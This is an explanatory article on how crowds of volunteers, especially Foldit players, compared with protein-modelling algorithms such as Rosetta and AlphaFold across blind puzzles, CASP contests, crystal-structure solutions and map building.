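# What crowds of people contributed to scientific search, compared with algorithms

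## What is a crowd asked to do in a scientific search?

In crowdsourced scientific search, many people, most of them not professionals in the field, look for the answer to one problem through a shared online platform. Since about 2008, volunteers have folded proteins, designed RNA molecules, steered atoms, sorted galaxies by shape, pieced shredded documents back together and worked on mathematical proofs this way. Computers were often working on the same problems at the same time, sometimes with software from the same laboratory. The projects therefore provide a record of what people added to the computers of the time, and for how long.

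### Searching a landscape

A search problem has a set of candidates and an objective, which is the number the searcher tries to raise or lower. In a very small example, the candidates are twelve positions in a row, each position has a score, and lower scores are better.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

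A simple algorithm starts at position 1 and keeps stepping to a neighbour with a lower score until no step helps. Its score falls from 7 to 5 to 3, and it stops at position 3, a local minimum where every small change makes the score worse. Better solutions exist at positions 7 and 11, but to reach them the algorithm would have to pass through scores of 8 and then 9, and it accepts only improvements. Programmers usually address this with randomness, by letting the algorithm sometimes accept a worse position or by running it many times and keeping the best result.

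None of this matters with twelve positions, because anyone can read along the row and find the 1, but a protein has too many possible shapes to check one by one. A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape determines what the protein does. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could be arranged in only three ways, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, about 5 × 10^47. A computer that tested a trillion of them every second would need roughly a billion billion times the age of the universe. Scientific American's *Gaming the System* (2010) gives an even larger figure, up to 10^80 seconds, for a protein to go through its possible structures one by one.

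In Scientific American's *Protein Computer Games* (2008), David Baker, the University of Washington biochemist whose group developed the protein-modelling software Rosetta, compares a protein to a ball on a sloping floor. The protein ends up in the shape with the lowest energy, as the ball ends up at the lowest point. The floor is full of dents, which makes the lowest point hard for a computer to find. *Citizen Science in European Research Infrastructures* (2024) classes the search for the lowest-energy shape as NP-hard, which in practice means that nobody expects one method to work quickly for every protein, though there may be shortcuts for particular ones.

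### Borrowed computers and borrowed eyes

If a search is too big for a laboratory's own machines, the laboratory can borrow other people's. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, defines volunteer computing as the use of consumer devices for high-throughput scientific computing. A volunteer installs a program that fetches jobs from the project's server, runs them at low priority and sends back the output. Anderson's team at Berkeley built BOINC, the software most such projects use. Volunteers' computers make errors and a few owners cheat, so BOINC can send the same job to two unrelated machines and accept the result only if the outputs agree. The largest projects each averaged about one petaFLOPS, or a million billion operations a second. Anderson estimated that renting that much computing power from Amazon would cost $42 million, while running a typical project costs about $100,000 a year.

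Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move as they fold, began in October 2000. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), more than 40,000 participants gave it 10,000 years of processor time in about twelve months. Twenty years later, the Covid pandemic brought many new volunteers. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues reported in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (2020) that the number of active devices grew from about 30,000 to over a million in less than three months, and that the project's peak speed was five times that of the fastest conventional supercomputer.

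None of these people needed to know anything about proteins. They supplied hardware and electricity, and the scientists supplied the algorithm. Running a million copies of an algorithm allows many more attempts to escape a local minimum, but it doesn't add a new way to escape. Donated computing also loses its use when a better algorithm comes along. Baker's volunteer project, Rosetta@home, averaged about one petaFLOPS when Anderson described it. On 17 May 2026, its site showed an empty job queue and less than a thousandth of that speed, though it still listed 1.39 million users. In 2025, the project had explained that researchers were using it less to predict structures because of AI models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor. It planned to use the volunteers' machines for drug screening instead.

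Human computation gives people the steps of a computation that machines do badly. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* introduced the ESP Game, whose players described pictures on the web when software could not. According to the University of Arizona's *Humans Help Solve Problems Computers Can't*, the game paired strangers online, showed both the same image and asked each to type the word they thought the other would type. A matching word is probably a true description, because the image is the main thing the two players have in common.

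Four years later, *reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, did the same for old books. Websites already required visitors to decipher distorted letters, to keep out automated programs. The team replaced the letters with scanned words that text-recognition software had failed to read. According to Harvard's account of the company, each visitor saw two words. The first had a known reading, which the system used to check that the visitor was human. The second was the unread word, and the system accepted a reading of it once several visitors had typed the same one.

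Agreement works as a check in both systems, as it does in BOINC, because there is a right answer and most competent parties will reach it independently. In a hard search, however, the candidate worth having may be one that only one person finds, and a vote would reject it.

### How a screensaver became a game

*Better together* (2020) records that Baker's group released Rosetta@home in 2005. Its screensaver showed volunteers the protein as their computer folded it, and some who watched began to complain. Baker recalled one telling him that the computer's random moves "are often just silly". *Protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick and Haydon, 2019) reports that by 2006, participants on the project's message boards were asking for something more hands-on.

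Baker described to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI, 2010) a kind of mistake that people could spot on the screen. Each amino acid has a side chain that sticks out from the backbone, and some side chains belong in the protein's core. A person could see a side chain pointing outwards and a hole in the core where it should go, but Rosetta moved things at random and was very unlikely to put it there. This is another example of a local minimum, because burying the side chain requires pulling part of the structure open, which makes the energy worse until the piece drops into place. Seth Cooper, a computer scientist who became one of the game's inventors, told Scientific American that a player might first have to bend a protein in directions that "seem totally wrong".

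The complaints were fairly weak evidence that people would do better. A volunteer at home saw one machine's attempt out of a huge number, and a search built on random moves looks silly most of the time even when it is working well. Finding out required letting people control the search themselves.

Baker told Zhao and Wang (2020), in *Protein designer David Baker*, that the idea of a game came up on a hike with a computer scientist, the father of one of his daughter's friends. *Protein Computer Games* credits the suggestion to a colleague, David Salesin, who put Baker in touch with the computer scientist Zoran Popović. Popović passed the project to Cooper, then his graduate student, and to the postdoc Adrien Treuille. Hand (2010), in *Citizen science*, reports that Baker also drew on Stardust@home, where volunteers searched 1.6 million microscope images for specks of interstellar dust.

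The result, Foldit, opened to the public in May 2008 and kept most of Rosetta. Its score came from Rosetta's energy function, with lower energy earning more points, and its buttons ran simplified versions of Rosetta's optimisation routines. Players took over the decisions about where to pull, what to hold still and when to accept a worse score for a while. Cooper said in *Gaming the System* that volunteer computing runs one algorithm on many computers, whereas each Foldit player has "their own algorithm, in a sense".

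*The challenge of designing scientific discovery games* (Cooper, Treuille and colleagues, 2010) defines a scientific discovery game as one that turns a class of computationally difficult problems into puzzles that non-experts can help to solve. The designers do not know the solutions, unlike in the ESP Game, where any player can name what is in the picture. Agreement between players therefore can't show which candidates are good, and the game has to rely on its scoring. Cooper and colleagues wanted a score that would allow many strategies and still match the best scientific model of the thing being scored. These two demands can conflict, as the Foldit team later learned.

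### What the crowd hands over

*Collective Creativity* (Yu, Nickerson and Sakamoto, 2012) sorts crowd projects by whether the task is routine and whether the output is more than the sum of the individual contributions. Under this scheme, Foldit and Eterna, a game in which players design RNA, are non-routine work with new results. The ESP Game and reCAPTCHA are routine work, and their output is just the sum of the labels people contribute. Galaxy Zoo, whose volunteers classify photographs of galaxies, fits neither group neatly, because the task is routine but volunteers have found astronomical phenomena that nobody was looking for.

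For comparing crowds with machines, it is more useful to ask what the crowd contributes. A crowd can contribute four kinds of things, which stay useful for different lengths of time.

A crowd can propose solutions, such as a folded protein or an RNA sequence, or judge images. Each proposed solution answers one puzzle and becomes obsolete if an algorithm later finds a better one. The judgements are useful as long as people read those images better than software does.

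A crowd can also contribute written methods. Brian Smith, a software engineer in Florida who once held the top rank in Foldit, had a signature move that other players called "Brianizing". He isolated a short segment of the protein, let the software minimise its energy, and worked his way along the backbone. Anyone can repeat a procedure like that, and a computer can run it overnight. Foldit later let players write their strategies as small programs called recipes. Yu and colleagues saw that players who no longer had to repeat an old strategy by hand could also spend their time inventing a new one.

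A crowd can also leave behind data that later train an algorithm, which may then replace the crowd while still drawing on its work. Folding@home's *FAH is enabling AI developments* describes BioEmu, an algorithm that takes a protein's sequence and generates the range of shapes the protein moves through. Researchers at Microsoft trained it partly on simulations that volunteers' computers had run. Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports that BioEmu imitates such simulations with a fraction of the computing power. These volunteers contributed processing power rather than judgement, but the labels and game moves that other crowds produce can also be used for training.

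### When is a comparison fair?

A claim that people beat an algorithm, or lost to one, needs five things behind it.

- Both sides must pursue the same objective. If players raise a game score while the algorithm lowers some other quantity, neither result says much about the other.
- Both must begin at the same starting point. This can decide the matter on its own. The chemist Peter Wolynes, who did not work on Foldit, noted in *Gaming the System* that computers were still better than players at starting from a completely unfolded chain, while people did well with structures that a computer had already partly folded.
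- The baseline, meaning the algorithm on the other side, must be a good one that somebody competent has tuned for the problem. A dispute over Quantum Moves, a game in which players steered atoms, later turned on this point.
- The budget of time and attempts must be stated for both sides. Foldit puzzles usually stayed open for a week, and some players spent six hours or more on each. The best of several thousand attempts will look impressive next to a single run even if the average player is no better than the software.
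- There must be a test that is independent of the score.

The last condition matters because a strong searcher, human or not, also finds the places where the score is wrong. Koepnick and Haydon report that when Foldit players moved from folding known proteins to designing new ones of a more complicated type, even the best-scoring designs failed to fold properly in the laboratory. Rosetta's energy function was inaccurate for certain backbone shapes that are rare in nature, and players regularly explored those shapes. The ESP Game had a milder version of this problem. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that players do best by typing obvious words, which a language model could often have predicted from the image's existing labels.

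Predicted protein structures can be tested well and independently against experimental results that no contestant has seen. *Achievements and challenges in structural bioinformatics and computational biophysics* (2014) dates a new era in the field from CASP, a recurring contest that tests prediction methods this way. The Foldit team also used unpublished structures when it first compared its players with Rosetta.

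The row of twelve positions shows how breaking one condition can change the result. Suppose ten players start at position 1 and can see only the scores next to them. Nine stop at the 3. The tenth continues over the 8, finds the 2 at position 7, and gives up on the slope beyond. The organisers then run an algorithm once from the same start. It sometimes accepts a worse position, and in one attempt out of five it gets over both humps to the 1, but this time it stays at the 3. The crowd wins, 2 against 3, after ten attempts to the algorithm's one.

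However, the crowd had ten attempts and the algorithm had one. With ten attempts, the algorithm would have a chance of 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent, of reaching the 1 at least once and so beating the crowd, without any change in the skill of either. If a laboratory then made both candidates and found that only position 7 worked, because the objective was wrong about position 11, the crowd's answer would have been the better one.

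Two questions recur across these projects. The first is whether more human effort can substitute for a more capable machine. The second is whether people can still check, follow and reuse what they and AI find together.

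## Did Foldit players predict protein structures better than the software of their day?

Foldit's players and Rosetta's automatic search both tried to lower the Rosetta energy of a protein model, which makes them easier to compare than most crowds and algorithms. How well the players did depended heavily on the kind of problem. In a comparison the Foldit team published in 2010, players beat one of Rosetta's protocols on five of ten blind puzzles. That summer, players entered an open contest and finished mostly in the middle of the field. A few months later, three players produced the model that let crystallographers solve a structure they had been trying to solve for more than a decade.

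### What the energy measures

Rosetta gives each protein model a single number, a weighted sum of separate terms:

E = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + w₃E₃ + …

*Incorporation of Noncanonical Amino Acids into Rosetta and Use in Computational Protein-Peptide Interface Design* lists the terms in Rosetta's energy function. One term lowers the energy when atoms are near each other, and another raises it when they are too near. A solvation term approximates the effect of the surrounding water. The function scores hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold much of a protein's shape together, according to how the bonding groups are oriented. Other terms come from statistics on known proteins, such as how often the backbone bends at a given pair of angles, so the energy reflects both physics and what proteins usually look like.

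The energy penalty for overlapping atoms makes the search hard. Even a slight overlap can raise the energy sharply when the fold as a whole is nearly right, so the energy landscape has many local minima, even near its lowest point. *Prospects for de novo phasing with de novo protein models* explains that Rosetta therefore has to readjust the whole protein after each trial move. On the processors of the time, refining one model of 100 amino acids took about an hour.

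Better searching helps only if the true structure has the lowest energy. The Foldit team thought it almost always did, and that Rosetta's main weakness was failing to find it. *Four Small Puzzles That Rosetta Doesn't Solve* (Das, 2011) describes exceptions. One was a protein of only 20 amino acids, small enough that search was not the main difficulty. Rosetta's energy function could not distinguish the true structure from wrong ones, so more skill at lowering the energy would not have helped. *Using experimental results of protein design to guide biomolecular energy-function development* traces a later group of failures to protein cores that Rosetta had packed too tightly.

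### The automatic search and the player's tools

The 2010 comparison tested Foldit players against a Rosetta protocol called "rebuild and refine", which starts from an existing model. The protocol rebuilds some or all of the chain from fragments, short pieces of backbone copied from known proteins, and makes random changes to the backbone's angles. It then repacks the side chains, adjusts the whole model to reach the nearest energy minimum, and keeps or discards the result depending on its energy.

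DiMaio (2013), in *Advances in Rosetta structure prediction for difficult molecular-replacement problems*, gives the rule for keeping a change in a related Rosetta procedure, the Metropolis criterion. A change that improves the score always passes. One that makes it worse by ΔE passes with probability

P = e^(−ΔE/T)

where T is a setting that controls how tolerant the search is. If T is 1, a change that is worse by 3 units passes about 5 per cent of the time, and one that is worse by 20 units passes about twice in a billion tries. The search can get over small bumps this way but will almost never make a long climb. Rebuild and refine also works in generations, carrying its low-energy models forward and dropping the rest, so a promising model with a bad energy tends not to survive.

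Foldit's "shake" button repacks the side chains, "wiggle" adjusts the model to lower its energy, and "rebuild" tries new fragments. Players can also pull the chain directly. Other tools rotate a helix (a coiled stretch of the chain) or change which strands lie next to each other in a sheet (straight stretches bonded side by side). Rubber bands draw two parts together while wiggle runs, and freezing holds a part still. Players can also turn down the penalty for crowded atoms during a large move and turn it up again afterwards.

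Foldit's display marks faults in the structure: atoms that clash, empty holes in the core, and water-avoiding side chains that stick out into the water. Few of the top players worked in biochemistry, but they could see that a side chain was out of place without knowing why it should be buried.

### Ten blind puzzles

While people played each of the ten puzzles, the public databases did not contain the protein's true structure or the structures of related proteins. Players and Rosetta received the same starting model or models. The team took the best-scoring model from each side and measured its error as an RMSD, the typical distance between matching atoms in the model and the true structure. RMSD is measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and a lower value means the model is closer to the true structure.

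| Puzzle | Amino acids | Players' error (Å) | Rosetta's error (Å) | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 986875 | 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 | Players better |
| 986698 | 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 | Players better |
| 987088 | 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 | Players better |
| 987162 | 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 | Players better |
| 986836 | 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 | Players better |
| 987076 | 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 | Similar |
| 986629 | 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Similar |
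| 987145 | 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 | Similar |
| 986844 | 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 | Rosetta better, both wrong |
| 986961 | 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 | Rosetta better, both wrong |

The team discounted Rosetta's two wins because its models were still basically incorrect, with errors of around 5.7 Å. That is reasonable, but the team counted the players' model for puzzle 986836 as a win even though its error was also 5.7 Å. Players had the lower error on six of the ten puzzles and Rosetta on four, and a fair coin tossed ten times would land heads at least six times in more than a third of trials. The average errors were also close, at 4.4 Å for players and 4.5 Å for Rosetta, although one very bad model accounts for much of the players' average.

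The first two rows are much stronger evidence. Players got within 2 Å of the true structure twice, and Rosetta never did. For many practical uses, getting that close matters more than the average, because a model that is 4 Å off may be no more useful than one that is 6 Å off.

In puzzle 986875, the starting model was about 4.3 Å from the true structure, and the last strand of the chain had swapped places with its neighbour in the sheet. To correct this, a player had to pull the strand out, move it past the other one and fit it back in, which meant unravelling a good part of the protein. The team's two-hour record of the top-scoring player shows the energy rising from −243 as the player pulled the structure apart. The player carried on anyway, got the strand into its new place, and then improved how the strands paired. By the end, the energy was well below −243.

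Some of Rosetta's runs also produced models with the strands partly swapped, but their energies were high and the protocol didn't carry them into the next generation. Its final model was further from the true structure than its starting model. The player was considering how the protein would look once the swap was complete, which can't be determined from the energy of a half-finished swap.

But only 8 per cent of the players on this puzzle made the swap correctly. The result shows that some people could do it and that the score was good enough to identify them afterwards.

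In puzzle 986698, players had ten Rosetta models to choose from, and the successful players chose the one closest to the true structure before improving it. Rosetta had the same ten models but didn't get as close. In the other puzzles that players won, they typically made the kind of repair Baker described, turning a helix or remodelling a loop so that an exposed side chain could go into the core.

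Players had trouble with puzzles that started from a fully stretched-out chain. The tools were sufficient to fold it, but it had no misplaced parts for players to notice. Like Wolynes, the team concluded that people did better with partly correct models.

The players also differed from one another in ways that runs of a single protocol do not. Some adjusted side chains by hand, and some put off wiggling until late in the puzzle. Within teams, some members specialised in openings and others in final polishing. The designers turned good players' strategies into new tools, and players could automate their own strategies as recipes.

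Rebuild and refine was a strong benchmark, written by the people who knew the energy function best. But it was only one protocol from one laboratory, so finding out whether players could beat protein prediction software in general required a wider contest.

### Against everyone else at CASP9

CASP, the recurring blind contest for protein structure prediction, held its ninth round in 2010. It registered 109 groups of human experts and 139 servers, which are programs that return predictions without human help. Foldit entered as one group and attempted targets of fewer than 165 amino acids. Like every other entrant, it could submit up to five models per target. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) reports how the players did.

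Many targets had relatives whose structures were already known. For these, Foldit added an Alignment Tool that let players "thread" the target's sequence along a relative's backbone, copying its shape. Players could also thread only part of the chain, which let them combine pieces of several structures. They still did worse than the best methods. Khatib and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation. As players kept lowering the energy, they moved the outer parts of the chain away from the relative's shape, which had been closer to the true structure.

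On one target, T0525, the submitted Foldit model with the highest game score was the least accurate of Foldit's five, according to the players' own Foldit Wiki. Accuracy here is measured by GDT-TS, a score from 0 to 100 for how much of a model lies close to the true structure. The model had 12,639 game points but a GDT-TS of 42, which ranked 265th out of 369 worldwide. A model with 12,447 points reached 63.9, slightly above Rosetta's best and a little below the best server's 66.2. A single target proves little about the rest, but on this one the players made the prediction worse by raising their score, which was the goal of the game.

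Foldit staff member beta_helix posted the official results in *Official CASP results and Exciting Upcoming Puzzle*. In the replies, a player named infjamc reviewed them and found that Foldit had mostly placed in the middle of the rankings. Its worst placings came on proteins with a good relative of known structure, and some of its best came on targets that most groups found difficult.

Targets without known relatives should have suited the players better, but the game score discouraged the large changes these targets needed. Players started from the five predictions that Rosetta's server had already submitted. The server had minimised those with the same energy function that produced the game score, so each model was already at a local energy minimum and almost any change lowered the score. Foldit's *CASP9 Puzzle 16* (2010) warned players that every other laboratory had the same five models,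 and that they would need to make significant changes to do well. Most still made only tiny adjustments, which the team called "tunneling" to the nearest minimum, and that minimum was usually wrong.

This seems to contradict puzzle 986875, where a player had climbed a long way uphill in energy. The difference may be that the 2010 puzzle had an obvious mistake, a strand in the wrong place, and fixing it led to a much lower energy. A well-optimised wrong model has fewer visible faults. The staff tried counting scores only for models that had moved a certain distance from the start, but players still found it hard to improve on the starting energy. Foldit's *The Return of CASP9* later announced new puzzles on some of the targets whose structures had not yet been released, this time with starting models from other groups' servers.

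Foldit players did very well on two targets. For one of them, T0581, Rosetta's server had used volunteers' computers to fold the protein from a stretched-out chain. One of its five models was remarkably accurate, but the server ranked it fourth. A Foldit team called the Void Crushers chose that model, moved the helix at the end of the chain into a better position, and submitted what Khatib and colleagues describe as the best model of this target from any group.

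CASP's assessors gave more of the credit to the computer. In *FM in CASP9*, Kinch, Shi and colleagues named the server's fourth model as the winner for target T0581. They noted that every human group that got the target right had apparently started from that model, so the Void Crushers were not the only group to recognise it. The Foldit players chose well and improved the model, but the server had already produced the fold. Human groups in general did well at CASP9 by re-ranking and improving the servers' models.

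The other success, TR624, was a refinement target, where groups try to improve a model that is already fairly good. Players got stuck at first, as they had elsewhere, so the staff damaged the model by randomly rebuilding everything except the regions that CASP's organisers had identified as correct. This gave the model a poor energy, so players could now gain many points by fixing the wrong parts, and they rebuilt several loops. The Void Crushers also threaded in part of one of their earlier solutions, and their model ranked first on what Khatib and colleagues call the hardest refinement problem of the contest.

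TR624 was the last refinement target of the round, so the staff could not try the same approach on the others. *Assessment of Refinement in CASP9*, by the refinement assessors Dill and MacCallum, reported little or no progress in the field as a whole, with "flashes of brilliance but lack of consistency", a phrase that also describes Foldit's results fairly well.

### The monkey virus protease

The staff applied what they had learned to the next puzzle, the protease of Mason-Pfizer monkey virus (M-PMV), which causes an AIDS-like disease in macaques. Like HIV, the virus needs this enzyme to cut its long proteins into working parts. HIV's protease is a major drug target, and it works only when two copies join. The M-PMV protease can exist as a single copy, so its structure might help chemists design drugs that keep the two copies of HIV's protease apart.

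Crystallographers had good crystals of the protein but could not work out its structure from their X-ray measurements. A crystal scatters X-rays into thousands of spots, 21,369 distinct ones in this case. A detector records how bright each spot is but not its phase, the position of the wave's peaks and troughs when it arrives. Calculating where the atoms are requires both brightness and phase.

Molecular replacement estimates the missing phases from a model that should resemble the protein. A program tries the model in different positions and orientations inside the crystal's repeating unit and computes how well each placement would explain the measured brightnesses. If one placement stands out, the crystallographer combines the phases calculated from the model with the measured brightnesses to make a rough map of the electrons in the crystal. The crystallographer then corrects the model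 to fit the map, which gives better phases and a clearer map, and repeats the process. The first model has to be reasonably good, and Foldit staff told players that the method generally fails when it is more than 2 Å off.

For over a decade, nobody had a good enough guess at the structure of the M-PMV protease. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011) report in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* that the crystallographers tried all the available programs with the known structures of related proteases, both as pairs and as single copies. They also tried a model of the M-PMV protease itself, made in 2003 by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that works on proteins in solution. Finally, they tried MR-Rosetta, a program that improves a model using both Rosetta's energy function and the X-ray data. MR-Rosetta had solved more than half of the cases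 where similarly good related structures were available, but it failed on this one.

Foldit's *Unsolved monkey virus protein* (2010) opened on 17 December and ran for three weeks. Players received ten versions of the NMR model and could combine regions from different versions with the Alignment Tool. All ten had poor Rosetta energies, with game scores between roughly −6,900 and −470, so players had a lot of room to improve them and no deep energy minimum to get stuck in. Players never saw the X-ray data. When one asked for it, beta_helix explained that without phases, they generally couldn't use it to identify even which stretches were helices or strands.

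A team called the Contenders found the solution. A player named spvincent threaded together parts of the NMR models and quickly got the strands into much better positions. A teammate, grabhorn, started from that model and improved the side chains in the core. A third member, mimi, then took grabhorn's version and tucked in a loop that had been in the wrong place.

Players had generated over a million models by then. The scientists screened the top-scoring ones with Phaser, a molecular replacement program, and mimi's stood out clearly. Within hours, automatic model-building showed that the solution was almost certainly right, and the team finished refining the structure a few days later.

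The Contenders ranked only third on Foldit's group leaderboard, with 10,412 points to the Void Crushers' 10,550. If the scientists had tested only the winning group's models, they might have missed the answer.

Gilski and colleagues later found that, over all the matching backbone positions, the players' model was 2.87 Å from the finished structure, compared with 4.33 Å and 5.51 Å for two versions of the NMR model they had improved. The core of the players' model was about as accurate as the cores of the related proteases that had already failed. Its advantage over those proteases was mostly in a flexible flap that folds over the enzyme's active site, which the players' model had in roughly the right shape.

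### How much the protease result proves

The players' model clearly made the difference, since MR-Rosetta had failed when it started from the existing models and succeeded when it started from this one. The X-ray data also tested the model independently of the game score, because they had played no part in making it and could have ruled it out. Very few crowd projects have had their results tested this strictly.

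The claim that only people could have solved M-PMV is harder to support. Software had already done the same job for other proteins. *phenix.mr_rosetta* cites several studies in which Rosetta improved a model enough to locate the protein in its crystal. The version of MR-Rosetta that failed on M-PMV kept the parts copied from a related protein almost fixed while it rebuilt the gaps between them. DiMaio later let those parts move as well, which produced clearly better models in two of nine test cases. In all nine, the program started from a correct placement in the crystal, so the test doesn't show whether the newer version could have solved M-PMV.

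Khatib and colleagues picked M-PMV from among MR-Rosetta's failures because it was small and a single copy, which made it the most suitable for Foldit. They gave the players starting models with poor energies because players had struggled without them at CASP9. These were sensible decisions, but a success on one carefully chosen protein doesn't give a success rate. Software and crystallographers also did all the work after the players produced their model, from finding it among the candidates to building the final structure.

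The players could also make any number of bad models in the contest without doing harm, because researchers could use the X-ray data to identify a good one. At CASP, a group has to choose which models to submit before anyone knows the answer. A crowd that is usually mediocre and occasionally excellent will therefore score poorly at CASP but can still be useful to a crystallographer.

The next CASP, in 2012, tested Foldit players in both ways. In *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category*, Nugent, Cozzetto and Jones (2014) ranked 36 groups by their typical result at improving a given model. Three Foldit entries came 17th, 18th and 19th. Only five groups, none of them from Foldit, did better than returning the starting model unchanged. The top group used molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move.

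The assessors then checked whether the refined models would have helped with molecular replacement, using a Phaser score on which anything above 60 almost always leads to a solved structure. For three of the 13 targets with suitable X-ray data, the starting model scored below 60 and the best refined model scored above it. Foldit teams produced two of those three refined models. Anthropic Dreams raised the score from 43 to 80 on one target, and the Void Crushers raised it from 51 to 72 on another.

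## What was left for protein players after AlphaFold?

Algorithms took over predicting a protein's shape from its sequence in 2020, at the fourteenth round of CASP. Google DeepMind's entry, AlphaFold 2, had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. The best model Foldit players made in the ten blind puzzles of 2010 was 1.4 Å off. The two measures differ slightly, but AlphaFold's typical result was probably better than the players' best.

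Foldit players continued to build models into experimental maps, design new proteins and design drug molecules. They have had successes in all three, but software now does much of the related work, and it is often hard to tell how much the players contributed to a result.

### Learning from known structures

Rosetta tries different shapes and keeps those with low energy. AlphaFold is a neural network that starts from the protein's sequence and related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many species are probably close in space. The network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from known structures, then predicts the position of each atom and estimates how reliable each part of the predicted structure is.

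Foldit players were good at tolerating a much worse energy for a while because they could see where a move was leading. AlphaFold doesn't predict structures through a series of moves that must each pass an energy test, so this skill lost most of its value for prediction.

AlphaFold still depended on a lot of human work. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 structures by 2020. Scientists had worked these out by experiment, often spending months or years on one protein. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (Petrides, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) points out that deep-learning predictors need an accurate archive to keep developing, and that the PDB contains many errors. Correcting them became one of the Foldit players' jobs.

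### Building a model into a map

Once crystallographers have the phases, they can calculate a three-dimensional map of electron density, which is highest around the atoms. A person or program then has to fit the protein chain into the map and decide where each amino acid goes. This is easier than predicting a structure without a map, because the map rules out most shapes, but mistakes are still possible where it is blurred.

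When Foldit first showed players such maps, the players ignored them. The score did not depend on the map, so their old strategies still earned the most points. Players started using the maps after the developers added a term to the score for how well the model fitted the density.

In *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues (2016) then held a contest on a yeast protein whose sequence resembled nothing in the PDB. The entrants were 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two programs, Phenix Autosolve and MR-Rosetta. All the human entrants received the same map and sequence, with no starting model. The best Foldit model came from a team in which one player made most of the moves and others refined the details.

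The main test was a number called R_free. It is based on the R factor, which compares the size of each X-ray reflection as measured (F_obs) with the size calculated from the model (F_calc):

R = Σ |F_obs − F_calc| / Σ F_obs

An R of 0.20 means that the two disagree by 20 per cent overall. A model-builder can lower R by fitting the model to noise, so crystallographers leave some of the reflections, usually 5 to 10 per cent, out of the refinement. R_free is R calculated on only those reflections, and a lower value is better.

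Foldit's models did badly on R_free at first. The game required players to model the whole chain, including floppy stretches that hardly show up in the data, which everyone else could leave out. The organisers therefore cut the Foldit models to the amino acids that the best crystallographer had included. After that, the top Foldit model had a marginally better R_free than the crystallographers' best, and the fewest clashes between atoms.

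The correction fairly removed a handicap of the game, but a professional made it, and deciding what to leave out is part of the job. The crowd also had 469 people, compared with two professionals. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that some of the difference came from the tools, since the crystallographers' program, Coot, checks only local geometry, while Foldit has the whole Rosetta energy function. The energy function can't be the full explanation, though, because MR-Rosetta used it too and produced a worse model. The result is good evidence that people with Foldit's tools could match experts on this protein, and weaker evidence that they were better.

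Three years later, Khatib, Desfosses and colleagues (2019) ran a similar comparison in *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists*. They used maps from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which images frozen molecules and has no phase problem. Players, one expert microscopist and four programs built models of four proteins from a soil bacterium. The players had finished models in less than 48 hours, mostly folding the chain by hand and running recipes towards the end.

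The table compares the players with the expert and with ARP/wARP, the program whose models fitted the maps best. Fit is the correlation between the model and the map around the atoms, where 1 is perfect. The clash score counts serious overlaps per thousand atoms, so lower is better.

| Protein | Players' fit | Expert's fit | ARP/wARP's fit | Players' clashes | Expert's clashes | ARP/wARP's clashes |
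|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afp1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0 | 3.52 | 7.66 |
| Afp5 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 8.38 |
| Afp7 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 4.81 | 8.38 |
| Afp9 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 10.27 |

(ARP/wARP has nearly identical published figures for Afp5 and Afp7, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

The expert's and ARP/wARP's models fitted slightly better than the players' on all four proteins, but the players' models had the fewest clashes every time. Khatib and colleagues argue that geometry should count for more at this resolution, 3.2 Å, because the map is too blurred to justify an odd-looking arrangement of atoms. This is reasonable, but it favours the players, whose score already included a detailed penalty for odd arrangements. The comparison is also weak evidence about today's software, because none of the four programs used the kind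 of neural network that researchers have since trained to build models into maps.

The same study shows how much the players depended on the cryo-EM map. On two targets from CASP's thirteenth round, players who started from other groups' predictions and had no experimental data never got close to the true fold. They reached it when they received a map of the same proteins.

### Repairing the archive

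Petrides and colleagues gave Foldit players 58 crystal structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), most of them chosen because they had many clashes between atoms and unlikely backbone angles. Each puzzle stayed open for a week and drew about 80,000 solutions on average. The team grouped similar solutions, refined the best-scoring 100 or so, and picked one winner per puzzle. It then ran both the winner and the original PDB model through PDB-REDO, an automatic pipeline that re-refines published structures, and compared the results.

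Overall geometry, measured by the MolProbity score, improved in 43 of the 58 cases. The score combines clashes with unusual backbone angles and side-chain positions, and is calculated from the model alone, without the X-ray data. R_free, which does use the data, showed no clear trend. It got worse in 29 cases, or half. Only eight of the changes were large enough to count as significant, four for the better and four for the worse.

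Much of the gain in geometry probably came from Foldit's scoring. Its Rosetta energy penalises much the same faults as MolProbity, so a player with a high score will nearly always have a good MolProbity result. The structures also had plenty of room to improve because their geometry was poor to begin with. R_free is the more independent test, but even it slightly favoured the players, because the team had picked the candidate with the lowest R_free as each winner.

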